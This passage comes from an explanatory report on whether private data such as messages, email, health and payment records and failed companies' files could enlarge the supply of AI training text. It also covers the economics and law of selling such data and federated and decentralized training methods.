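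Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text closed platforms hold by assuming it is proportional to their traffic. Facebook's figures, including its 3.6% share of web traffic, give a total of about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 1,370 trillion from Twitter's figures, 580 trillion from Instagram's and 140 trillion from those of Reddit, an open site included as a check. The researchers took the geometric mean of the four estimates, 760 trillion, and expect it to be right only to within a factor of ten.

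Villalobos and colleagues based their messaging estimate on a 2020 report that Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day. A sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words. They count this as 4.5 tokens, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year and a stock of just over a quadrillion (1,000 trillion). But they seem to have multiplied the number of words by 0.8 when they should have divided. At 0.8 words per token, the average message is about 7 tokens, and the stock rises to more than 1.5 quadrillion.

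Email may be larger still. People receive over 300 billion emails a day, most of them advertisements, newsletters and other mass mailings. If a tenth are unique and average 50 words, one year of email contains 625 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues compare this single year with the whole stock on closed platforms. Ten years of email at that rate would be about 6 quadrillion tokens, provided that people kept it all and the guess that a tenth are unique is right.

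They left email out of their forecast and rounded the other two sources to a quadrillion tokens each. Together with a high estimate of another quadrillion for the indexed web, that makes 3 quadrillion, which they say would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. The table below starts from their central estimate for the indexed web instead, and assumes that private text is as usable as web text:

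| Raw stock | Trillions of tokens | Delay if datasets grow 2.4 times a year | Delay at 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed web | 510 | – | – |
| With closed platforms and messages | 2,510 | 1.8 years | 4.7 years |
| With ten years of email as well | 8,760 | 3.2 years | 8.5 years |

The real delay would probably be shorter. Villalobos and colleagues expect social media posts to be considerably worse training text than web pages, and they know of little evidence on the quality of private messages. A six-word message also means little without the conversation around it. Several competing companies hold this text, so no developer is likely to train on all of it. The people who wrote it never expected anyone to train AI on it, so doing so would be a serious breach of their privacy.

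### What a far larger supply would do

Suppose that private data nevertheless made the usable stock a thousand times larger. With training sets growing 2.4 times a year, the new supply would last

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(2.4) ≈ 7.9 years

A stock a million times larger would last about 16 years. At the slower recent growth of 1.4 times a year, a stock a thousand times larger would last about 20 years. These delays are useful, but much shorter than readers might expect from such large increases.

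Computing power would limit developers long before they had used a million times more data. Under the compute-optimal rule, C = 6D²/20, so compute rises with the square of the number of tokens:

(1 million)² = 1 trillion

A training run with a trillion times Grok 4's compute would take 5 × 10³⁸ FLOP, a billion times what Epoch AI projects for the largest models of 2030. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year after 2030, it would take about 13 more years to reach that level.

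Trask and Strahm themselves use similar reasoning to reject the idea that secretive laboratories already use 10 to 100 times more data than others. They argue that this would take 10 to 100 times more compute. The same objection applies much more strongly to using a million times more data.

If a developer kept the model the same size, training on a million times more text would take only a million times more compute, but the model would soon stop benefiting. By the refitted loss formula, even unlimited text would have lowered the loss of Llama 3 70B by just 0.032.

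A developer could still benefit from a very large pool of data by selecting the most useful thousandth of it. The case for private data therefore has to rest on what the records contain rather than how many there are.

### What private records contain that the web lacks

Trask and Strahm make this argument too. They point to health records, financial transactions, industrial sensor readings and unpublished research, and argue that organisations keep such data accurate because they depend on it for decisions.

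Failed experiments are a good example of what the web leaves out. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 catalysts and five work. Its paper will probably describe the five, while the other 195 results stay in its files. A model trained only on the paper learns which catalysts work but has few of the failures it would need to learn why.

Science also produces enormous amounts of data. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2015 forecast that genomics would produce 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, at least 11,000 times the size of Llama 4 Behemoth's training set. They caution that nobody knows how much language models can benefit from such data.

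The accuracy of this data is less certain than Trask and Strahm suggest. *AI三大投入中，普通企业只有一张牌* (刘 and 段, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes factories whose systems come from different makers and decades and record the same things in incompatible ways. It cites a 2024 survey in which only about 12% of organisations thought their data good and accessible enough for effective use of AI. A company may keep accurate invoices because it needs them, but still have maintenance logs that nobody can interpret.

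They also point out that the most valuable knowledge may not be in the records. A patient's file gives the doctor's diagnosis but usually leaves out the alternatives the doctor considered and the reasons for rejecting them. An experienced engineer decides what to check first when a machine fails, but rarely writes it down. Opening every hospital and factory archive would not supply this reasoning, so someone would have to start recording it.

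Programming is the exception, and 刘 and 段 think this helps explain why AI has advanced so far there. Programmers publish their code together with its revisions, reviews and discussions of errors, so a model can learn from how a program was developed as well as from the finished version. Company files that recorded other kinds of work in such detail would be much more valuable than their size suggests.

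### What models have learned from health records

The clearest evidence that pooling private records helps comes from medicine. Researchers turn each patient's history into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, test results and the time between them. A model learns to predict the next code, as a language model predicts the next token. To estimate a patient's risk, researchers have the model continue the history many times. If 5 of 20 simulated futures include a return to hospital within 30 days, the estimated risk is 25%.

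Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, trained foundation models on electronic health records from a single Boston hospital. The training set held 267 million tokens from about 217,000 patients. Predictions improved with model size up to 28 million parameters, but then the gains levelled off because there was too little data.

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, had over 500 times as much data. It came from Cosmos, a collection of medical records that 310 health systems have contributed to through the records company Epic. After filtering, the data covered 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients, or 151 billion tokens. The team trained models called Comet with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters. Predictions generally improved with each increase in size, and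 most had not levelled off at the largest size.

The two studies used different patients and tasks, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference. But one would expect this difference if a single hospital holds too little data for a large model and many hospitals together hold enough.

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks against models built for each task. The largest Comet model had an AUC of 0.770 for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.717 for the best specialised model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who returned than to a random patient who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Comet also did better than the specialised models on most tasks for patients with type 2 diabetes.

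For patients with high levels of cholesterol or other blood fats, the largest Comet model scored below the specialised models on every diagnosis task, and the researchers could not explain why. When predicting new cases of six diseases in the general population, it had the higher AUC for only one, although it did better on all six by a measure more suited to rare events.

The specialised models learned from the same health records, so these comparisons show the benefit of general pretraining on private data. They don't show how much better Comet is than a language model trained on public text. That comparison would test Trask and Strahm's claim more directly.

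Medical records also run short surprisingly soon. Waxler and colleagues found that the best ratio for training on these records was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for ordinary text. Their largest model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, which took at least 11 passes over the data. The records average about 1,300 tokens per patient, so similar records for all 8 billion people would contain around 10 trillion tokens. That is fewer than Llama 3's training set and, at 1,000 tokens per parameter, enough for one model of about 10 billion parameters.

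That total leaves out doctors' notes, scans and genetic data, which could make it much larger. The coded part of health records can't replace web text in volume, but it is valuable for predicting what happens to patients, and public text can't substitute for it there.

### What models have learned from payments

Financial companies have trained similar models on their customers' transactions. Visa described one in *TransactionGPT* (2025), and the digital bank Nubank described another in *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025). *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that Revolut trained. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ant International's model, the largest of the four.

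| Company | Training data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Billions of transactions | 22% better than the model in use on a key measure of spotting anomalies |
| Nubank | Customers' transactions | AUC for predicting credit default up 1.25%, three times the gain from a typical new model |
| Revolut | 24 billion events from 26 million users | Better than specialised models on six kinds of task |
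| Ant International | Mainly its own payment data | Share of payments lost to fraud 38% lower than with an older model |

Ant's result comes from the most realistic test, which used live card payments from June to October 2026. The company randomly assigned payments to the new model or one of two older ones. For the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored as riskiest included 30% of those that later proved bad, compared with 7% and 17% for the older models. The models then used the same rules to decide which payments to stop. Over the whole test, the new model's loss rate was 38% below that of the weaker older model and 24% below that of the stronger one.

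Part of that gain comes from a better design. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Han and colleagues trained two models of the same design on labelled examples from a business whose payment histories they had left out of the pretraining data. One model had been pretrained on other businesses' payments and the other had not. The pretrained model did 34.5% better on the company's main measure, so what a model learns from one business's records can help with another's.

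Combining data from different businesses also helped, but less consistently. With a quarter of the labelled examples, pretraining on an equal mixture of two merchant groups' histories beat pretraining on the target group's histories alone, for both groups and on both measures. With a tenth of the examples, the mixture did better on one measure and worse on the other.

Some tasks gained much less. *CADENCE* (2026), a study of forecasting business cash flow, notes that Revolut's models were only modestly better than earlier methods at predicting whether a subscription payment would recur. A model a hundred times larger did hardly better, and adding a component pretrained on ordinary text made almost no difference. Whether a subscription continues may depend on decisions that don't show up in earlier payments.

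These datasets are again small by the standards of language models. Revolut's dataset held 207 billion tokens, slightly fewer than in the million Harvard library volumes described earlier. For another model, *TREASURE* (2025), Visa sampled six billion transactions from 30 million cardholders. Each transaction has 16 main attributes, so the sample holds about 100 billion values, and the model made 20 passes over them. Visa has far more transactions, but each one adds only a few numbers and codes.

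The payment models are all specialists, so they don't show that a general language model would write or reason better after training on bank records. Visa's model was more accurate on payment tasks than language models adapted to them, which suggests that public text contains little information about spending patterns. Training on payment data may help just as little with most other subjects. The companies built these models from data they already held, so some of the value of private data is available without sharing. Sharing would matter most where a single owner has too few records, as the Boston hospital did.

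### Books, archives and the files of closed companies

Dormant data is harder to measure because much of it has no catalogue. Books are the best documented. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million distinct books, and by 2019 it had scanned more than 40 million. At the Harvard average of about 240,000 tokens per volume, the remaining 90 million would hold roughly 22 trillion tokens. That is more than a fifth of the middle estimate for good, unique text on the indexed web, and editors have already checked most of the text in these books. But if training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 each year, adding the books would delay running out of text by less than three months.

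Archives hold more varied material, but it is in worse condition. The US National Archives alone has over 13 billion pages of paper records, most of them unscanned. At 400 tokens a page, they would contain about 5 trillion tokens, though many pages are forms or handwriting that software reads badly. This would be a modest addition to the supply of English text, but for a language with little text on the web, a national archive or a century of local newspapers could be the largest source left.

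Nobody seems to have measured how much text defunct companies leave behind, but Enron's emails allow a rough estimate. After the energy company collapsed in 2001, US regulators released about half a million emails from some 150 employees. At 50 words each, they contain about 30 million tokens. Enron had around 20,000 employees, so all their mail might have come to 4 billion tokens, and a thousand failed companies of that size would yield about 4 trillion. Reports, designs and customer files would add to this.

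Such files could still be unusually useful, because they show work in progress. A project's emails, drafts and budgets can show what people knew, what they decided and how it turned out. This is close to the record of expert judgement that 刘 and 段 find missing. A closed company also has no business left to protect, although the privacy of its former staff and customers still matters.

How long such data stays useful depends on its subject. Ostroukhov and colleagues trained on only 25 months of Revolut's data, partly because older events reflect products and habits that no longer exist. A failed bank's payment records from the 1990s would therefore be little help against fraud today, but a failed drug company's test results are as accurate as when they were recorded. Even data that stays useful may not have been kept, since IDC found that storage costs discourage organisations from keeping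 old data even when they believe it has value.

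## Why does private data stay locked, and what does it cost to buy?

Owners keep private data locked mainly because they lose control of it once they sell a copy, and often need other people's permission to sell it. AI developers now spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on licences and company files, but they buy mostly from publishers, online platforms and defunct companies.

### Why owners keep data to themselves

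Using data doesn't use it up. 刘 and 段 point out that a tonne of iron ore can go into only one furnace, while many institutions can use the same medical record at once. Copying also costs almost nothing, so the total benefit is greatest when everyone with a use for the data has it. But owners can refuse access and often have good reason to.

Private data stays locked partly because buyers can't judge it without seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A developer may not know whether a factory's maintenance logs will improve its model until it has trained on them. The factory can offer a sample, but the developer has to trust that the rest is as good.

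Trask and Strahm argue that selling a copy of data also makes every buyer a rival in its future use and sale. The buyer gets every possible use of the data at once, including uses that neither side has thought of, so the owner can't charge for its full value.

Suppose sharing a bank's records of unpaid loans with a rival would earn the rival $4 million, cost the bank $6 million in lost business, and save borrowers $5 million through cheaper loans. Sharing would produce a net gain of $3 million. But the rival won't pay more than $4 million and the bank won't accept less than $6 million, so the bank doesn't share the records.

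Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti modeled this problem across the whole economy in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). When firms own the data, they hoard it because they fear a competitor will use it to replace them, and they may also give too little weight to their customers' privacy. When consumers own it, they sell it to many firms and weigh the payment against their own loss of privacy. In their model, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome.

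### Why people may also sell too much

Daron Acemoglu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Too Much Data* (2022), because one person's data also reveals things about others. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, about 270,000 people installed a Facebook quiz app, and its developer obtained data on up to 87 million users, most of them friends of the people who installed it.

In a simple version of their argument, two colleagues' private details have a correlation of 0.8. Once a company has the first person's data, its uncertainty about the second, measured by variance, falls by 0.8², or 64%. If the second person would want $100 to reveal everything, only 36% of the secret is left to protect, so they will sell for $36. The first person faces the same choice. The company can therefore pay $72 in total for data whose exposure does the pair $200 of harm. If the data is worth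 $150 to the company, the sale goes ahead even though it leaves the company and the two colleagues $50 worse off in total.

These results conflict because consumer ownership of data, Jones and Tonetti's solution, works less well if each sale exposes other people. AI training can face both problems at once: too little sharing of some data and sales of other data that expose third parties. Too little sharing is the likelier problem for a factory's sensor readings, which reveal little about anyone outside the company. An employee's emails contain details about colleagues and customers who have no say in a sale.

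### What privacy law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Consent is one basis. Another is a "legitimate interest", which applies if the use is necessary and people's rights don't outweigh the interest. Companies can also use the data only for the purposes for which they collected it, or compatible ones. An airline that collected emails to run flights can't simply sell them for AI training. The maximum fine for serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

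In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train models. It left regulators to decide case by case and warned that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it.

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a patient's permission before a hospital or insurer can sell identifiable records. The law doesn't cover de-identified records, which a hospital can create by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

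Removing names alone doesn't make records anonymous. A typical US postcode area has about 10,000 residents, while 80 years of birth dates and two sexes give 58,400 possible combinations, so most residents have a combination that nobody else in the area has. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, birth date and sex could single out 87% of Americans. Free text is even harder to anonymize, which helps explain why large collections of medical records often leave out doctors' notes.

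The law protects trade secrets only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, so a careless sale can permanently end the protection. A company's files may also contain its customers' secrets, which it has promised by contract not to share.

### What US courts have decided about copyright

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Federal trial judges reached different results on AI training in 2025, and other courts don't have to follow their rulings.

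In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February that a company had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries of court decisions. The tool competed directly with the service that published the summaries, and it didn't generate text.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June that training a language model on books was fair use, and that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought. But the company had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use.

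Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, to settle claims over pirated copies of about 482,000 books. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and gives no permission for future training. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so damages at trial could in theory have exceeded $70 billion.

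The $3,000 is therefore compensation for piracy rather than a market price. At that rate, the roughly 90 million books that Google had not scanned by 2019 would cost $270 billion. If other courts follow Alsup's ruling, a developer could instead buy one print copy of each and scan it. At $20 a copy, that would cost $1.8 billion plus the cost of scanning, although many old books are no longer for sale.

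Fair use does little to open private data because it doesn't require a hospital or a bank to hand over its files. It can excuse a developer for copying files the developer already has.

### What publishers and platforms charge

The best-known licences cover material that people can already read online. Liu and Duan put Reddit's deal with Google at about $60 million a year, and News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI at more than $250 million in total. In 2025, The New York Times agreed to license its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2024, the book publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, split equally between author and publisher.

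These sellers can part with a copy because they keep producing new material. News soon loses value, so a developer who wants current articles has to keep paying. A hospital's records of a rare disease stay useful for much longer, so one sale gives away more of their value.

Sellers have also begun to separate the right to train a model on their data from the right to look things up in it. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that lets AI research products retrieve passages from selected books but withholds the right to train on them. The publisher can then charge for continued access, and the buyer doesn't get a permanent copy inside a model.

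Sometimes the company that hosts the data blocks access to it. McLaughlin and Palazzolo report in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, stopped other software firms from searching or storing its customers' messages, even with the customers' permission. So a business may own its messages but be unable to give another company convenient access to them.

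### The trade in company files

Since 2025, developers have also been buying the internal files of failed start-ups, mainly to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives the example of a website fault. A support ticket records the problem, Slack messages contain the engineers' discussion, an email gives the solution, and the code history shows the repair. Together, these records show how a problem was solved step by step, and such examples are hard to find on the web.

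The same report describes an offer to Warmly, a start-up that agreed in June 2026 to be bought by the software company HubSpot. Eight days after the deal was announced, Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, emailed Warmly's chief executive, Max Greenwald. It offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's Slack messages, code records, documents and meeting transcripts. Greenwald refused this and several similar offers.

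Founders whose companies are closing have less reason to refuse. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups wind down, runs a marketplace where founders can license code to approved buyers and, in a trial version, sell workplace documents and messages. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the marketplace has handled more than 150 deals since April and that 47% of SimpleClosure's deals now include code or data. One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for a crypto start-up's code and expected around $15,000 more for its workplace data. *AI’s New Training Data* (beSpacific), which quotes an extract from Forbes, describes the sale of 13 years of messages, tickets and emails from the captioning company cielo24.

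The market is growing fast. 财联社 reports that Protege, which helps companies judge whether their data can be sold, had handled at least $100 million in data deals in 2026 by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

Individuals and companies still in business also get offers for their data. In June 2026, Google invited some Android developers to sell it the code behind their apps, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Google promised that the deal was non-exclusive and that developers would keep their rights. The invitation didn't mention AI, although a linked page did.

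The journalist Jules Roscoe describes another offer in Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*. Handshake, a job-search company that also supplies AI laboratories, offered $1,000 for the full record of a single story, including the pitch, interview transcripts, drafts and any correction, as long as it contained at least 50 documents. Handshake said it used such material to test how well AI does professional work. Roscoe saw no ethical case for accepting.

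### What Google paid for an airline's files

The largest known sale of a failed company's files came from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google bought the files at auction in August for $10 million, beating Mercor's bid of $7.5 million. 虎嗅网's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026) counts about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, which means Google paid about 1.67 cents per item. SmarterArticles reports higher totals from a November court filing: 1.9 billion emails, 664 million Teams items and 91 million other files, which would lower the price to about 0.4 cents per item.

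At 50 words per email and 7 tokens per message, the assumptions used earlier for private text, the higher totals give about 120 billion tokens of emails and messages. We can then compare the price with others:

| Data | Price | Assumed size | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages rewritten by a small model | $90,000 | 1 trillion tokens | $0.09 |
| Spirit's emails and messages | $10 million | 120 billion tokens | about $80 |
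| A book in the Anthropic settlement | $3,000 | 240,000 tokens | $12,500 |
| One set of Handshake documents | $1,000 | 50,000 tokens | $20,000 |
| A HarperCollins book for three years | $5,000 | 240,000 tokens | about $21,000 |

The comparison is rough, because the prices are for different rights and nobody has published the number of tokens in most of these collections. Duplicates in Spirit's mail would raise the true price per token, while the other files in the sale would lower it. Even so, Handshake offered about 250 times as much per token as Google did. Buyers evidently pay much more for a complete record of one piece of work than for an unsorted archive.

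Buyers still have little evidence of what they are getting. According to Newsroom America's summary, no company has released tests comparing this kind of data with the alternatives. Nick Heiner, who leads work on practice environments for agents at the data company Surge AI, said that one company's Slack conversations alone, if varied and detailed enough, may be worth more than all of another company's messages, emails and calendars. Arrow's problem therefore remains, and prices so far are mostly informed guesses.

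### What employees can object to

Employers often own what their staff write at work, but staff don't write it expecting outsiders to train AI on it. According to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026), companies often sell this writing without their workers' knowledge.

Spirit's flight attendants objected to the sale through their union, and 121 federal lawmakers also criticised it. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that the union withdrew its objection on November 9 after Google accepted new limits. Google agreed to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. Google and the union would choose an independent assessor to check that the remaining data had been properly de-identified. Google also promised not to try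 to identify anyone. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17.

Reports differ on whether Google's deal for Spirit Airlines data included passengers' data. 虎嗅网 wrote in August that the sale left out passenger and frequent-flyer records, but Broderick (2026), in *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*, lists booking and frequent-flyer information among the files. The terms may have changed between the two reports, or one report may be wrong.

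Anonymising so many messages is difficult. If each of the 1.9 billion emails contained one name, software that caught 99.9% of names would still miss 1.9 million. A message can also identify its writer without a name, for example by describing an accident on a particular flight. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or breaches such a dataset, "someone always finds an opening to connect all the data points". Google's promise applies only to Google, so it wouldn't restrain anyone who stole the data.

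Most American workers have no union to negotiate for them. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that lawmakers in Washington state are promoting a bill to ban sales of workplace records, even after de-identification. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, said state law lets employers treat workers' messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". A ban would protect employees better than de-identification, but it would also block access to some of the most useful records of how people work.

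### Training on a company's own users

A developer with a popular product doesn't need to buy all its data. Several large companies entered 2026 with policies that let them train on consumers' data unless the user changed a setting or objected:

| Company | What it may train on | User's choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer ChatGPT conversations | On by default, with a setting to turn it off |
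| Google | Some Gemini app conversations | On by default for adults, with a setting to turn it off |
| Anthropic | Consumer Claude conversations | Users must choose, but the switch starts in the "on" position |
| Meta | Adults' public posts and conversations with Meta AI | On by default, with a right to object in the EU |
| LinkedIn | Profiles and public posts | On by default, with a setting to turn it off |
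| X | Public posts and conversations with Grok | On by default, with a setting to turn it off |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't train on their business customers' data by default. Businesses can negotiate terms or switch providers, while many consumers never look at the setting that controls whether their data is used for training.

Conversations with chatbots could supply a lot of text. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt has 50 tokens, one day of prompts contains about as much text as Spirit's whole archive of emails and messages. Much of it will be repetitive, but users also correct wrong answers and explain what they wanted, which web pages rarely show.

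European regulators have restricted AI training on users' posts without banning it. In August 2024, X agreed to stop training Grok on posts it had collected from EU users over the previous three months, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission took it to court. Meta had paused its own plans that June at the Commission's request. It went ahead in May 2025 after giving users clearer notices and an easier way to object, and a German court in Cologne refused to stop it.

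The US Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrote its privacy policy to allow AI training. In 2021, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with users' photos. But Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) notes that few rules directly govern how a chatbot may use what people confide in it to influence them. Users therefore depend heavily on companies keeping their promises.

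### Who can buy access

Buying private data works best for large developers that need examples of particular kinds of work. Google could pay $10 million for one airline's files without knowing how much they would help. A university or small company can rarely take that risk, and it usually doesn't have conversations from millions of users to train on instead.

Purchases of company files add little to the total supply of text. Matching the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training set would take about 300 archives the size of Spirit's emails and messages. Even at Spirit's low price per token, Protege's $100 million of deals would have bought about 1.2 trillion tokens, or 3% of that set.

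The pattern of sales also supports Trask and Strahm's explanation of why owners hoard data. A failed start-up has no business left for a buyer to compete with, and a news publisher can keep selling new articles. Working hospitals, banks and manufacturers have neither advantage. A higher price might make up for lost business, but it wouldn't give them back control of the copy or end their duties to the people in their records.

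## Can a model learn from data that never leaves its owner?

A model can learn from records that stay inside a hospital or a bank if the institution shares something else instead. Depending on the scheme, it shares changes to the model's parameters, a trained piece of the model, or a short passage that answers a question. Each approach has worked in experiments, but most of those used small models or public text in place of private data.

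### Federated learning step by step

In federated learning, a coordinator trains one model on many owners' data in repeated rounds:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to the owners taking part.
2. Each owner trains its copy on its own data for a while.
3. Each owner sends back an update, which lists how much every parameter changed.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, usually giving more weight to owners with more data, and applies the average to the model.

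Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50. A hospital with 3,000 records moves it to 0.56, and a clinic with 1,000 records moves it to 0.48. The average, weighted by number of records, is (3 × 0.56 + 0.48) ÷ 4 = 0.54, and both sites start the next round from that value. Google has used this method since 2017 to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard without collecting what people type.

An update can still reveal the data it was computed from. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images and sentences from the parameter changes computed on small batches. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the coordinator. Each pair of owners agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the true updates are 5 and 9 and the secret number is 17, the coordinator receives 22 and −8, which reveal little separately but add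 up to the correct total of 14. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google found in 2017 that a practical version less than doubled the traffic.

### Why language models are harder to train this way

Ordinary training combines updates after every batch of text, which requires sending far too much data for the internet to handle. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 updates to train. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, exchanging one update would take eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

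The main remedy is to exchange updates less often. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site can train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. That would cut the 5,000 years to about ten, which is still too long, so developers also compress the updates. But quality falls as more sites join. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the training compute would, and a simple extrapolation suggests 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a single data centre.

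When owners exchange updates less often, their copies of the model drift further apart, especially if their data is very different, such as legal contracts and program code. The average of two very different models may perform poorly at everything. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, code, tool use and safety, then averaged them once at the end. The result scored 6.5 on their tests, while the model they had started from scored 31.3. Federated learning avoids this by averaging before the copies have drifted far, so owners with very different data can't reduce communication as much.

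Many data owners also lack the hardware for federated learning. In *Photon*, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) used it to train language models with up to 7 billion parameters, with 64 to 512 times less communication than standard methods. The models predicted text slightly better than centrally trained ones, but each participant needed enough memory to train the full model and an average connection of 2.5 gigabits a second, about 40 times the home upload speed above. A hospital group might meet these requirements, but a town archive would not.

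Owners' hardware will also differ in speed and reliability, and in ordinary DiLoCo every site waits for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes the wait. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, gives less weight to sites that have processed less text, and lets a failed site catch up later. With eight groups of chips, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well as ordinarily trained ones. Google ran all eight groups and could choose how to divide the text among them, so the test didn't cover owners with very different data.

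### The largest runs so far

The largest known training runs conducted over the internet are listed below. The compute figures come from the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
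| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight NVIDIA B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | Anyone, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update. Each number took 14 bits, 2 for its rough value and 12 for its position. This shrank an update from about 288 gigabytes to 2. Participants kept what they hadn't sent and added it to later updates, so little of it was lost. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text in a data centre. Covenant-72B did worse on HellaSwag, scoring 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%.

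Pluralis Research instead split the model itself, so that no participant had to hold all of it. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributors joined and left. The run got 63% as much training out of its computing power as a central cluster of H100 chips would have. When a model is split, participants pass each other intermediate results computed from the text, which would be another possible leak if the text were private.

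Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in runs like it was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. But it thought these runs were unlikely to catch up this decade because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips.

All four models trained on public text, so these projects show how to share computing power rather than data. Covenant-72B's check for cheating depended on the text being public. A program tested whether each participant's update improved predictions of the text assigned to that participant more than it improved predictions of other text. Nobody can run that check on a hospital's records without seeing them, so a federation of private owners would need to trust its members or find another way to detect careless or malicious updates.

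### FlexOlmo: each owner trains a separate module

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) says it designed FlexOlmo for owners who worry about losing control of their data, along with its value and the credit for it. Each owner independently trains a separate part of a mixture-of-experts model and contributes the trained part.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) began with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Every layer of the model contains a feed-forward network, which processes one token at a time and seems to store much of the model's knowledge. Each owner copies these networks, freezes the rest of the model, and trains the copy on private text while the frozen original runs beside it. The trained copy is the owner's module, or expert. Because every module has learned to work with the same frozen model, modules from owners who had no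 contact can work together. A version whose modules were not trained this way scored 38.8 on average, compared with 46.7 for the version whose modules were.

The router that assigns tokens to modules normally learns from everyone's data at once. In FlexOlmo, each owner instead makes a list of numbers that describes its own text, starting from the average of a sample of its documents and then adjusting it during training. At each layer, the router multiplies this list by the numbers that represent the current token and adds up the products. The modules with the highest totals process the token, and the model blends their outputs:

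y = w₁M₁(x) + w₂M₂(x) + …

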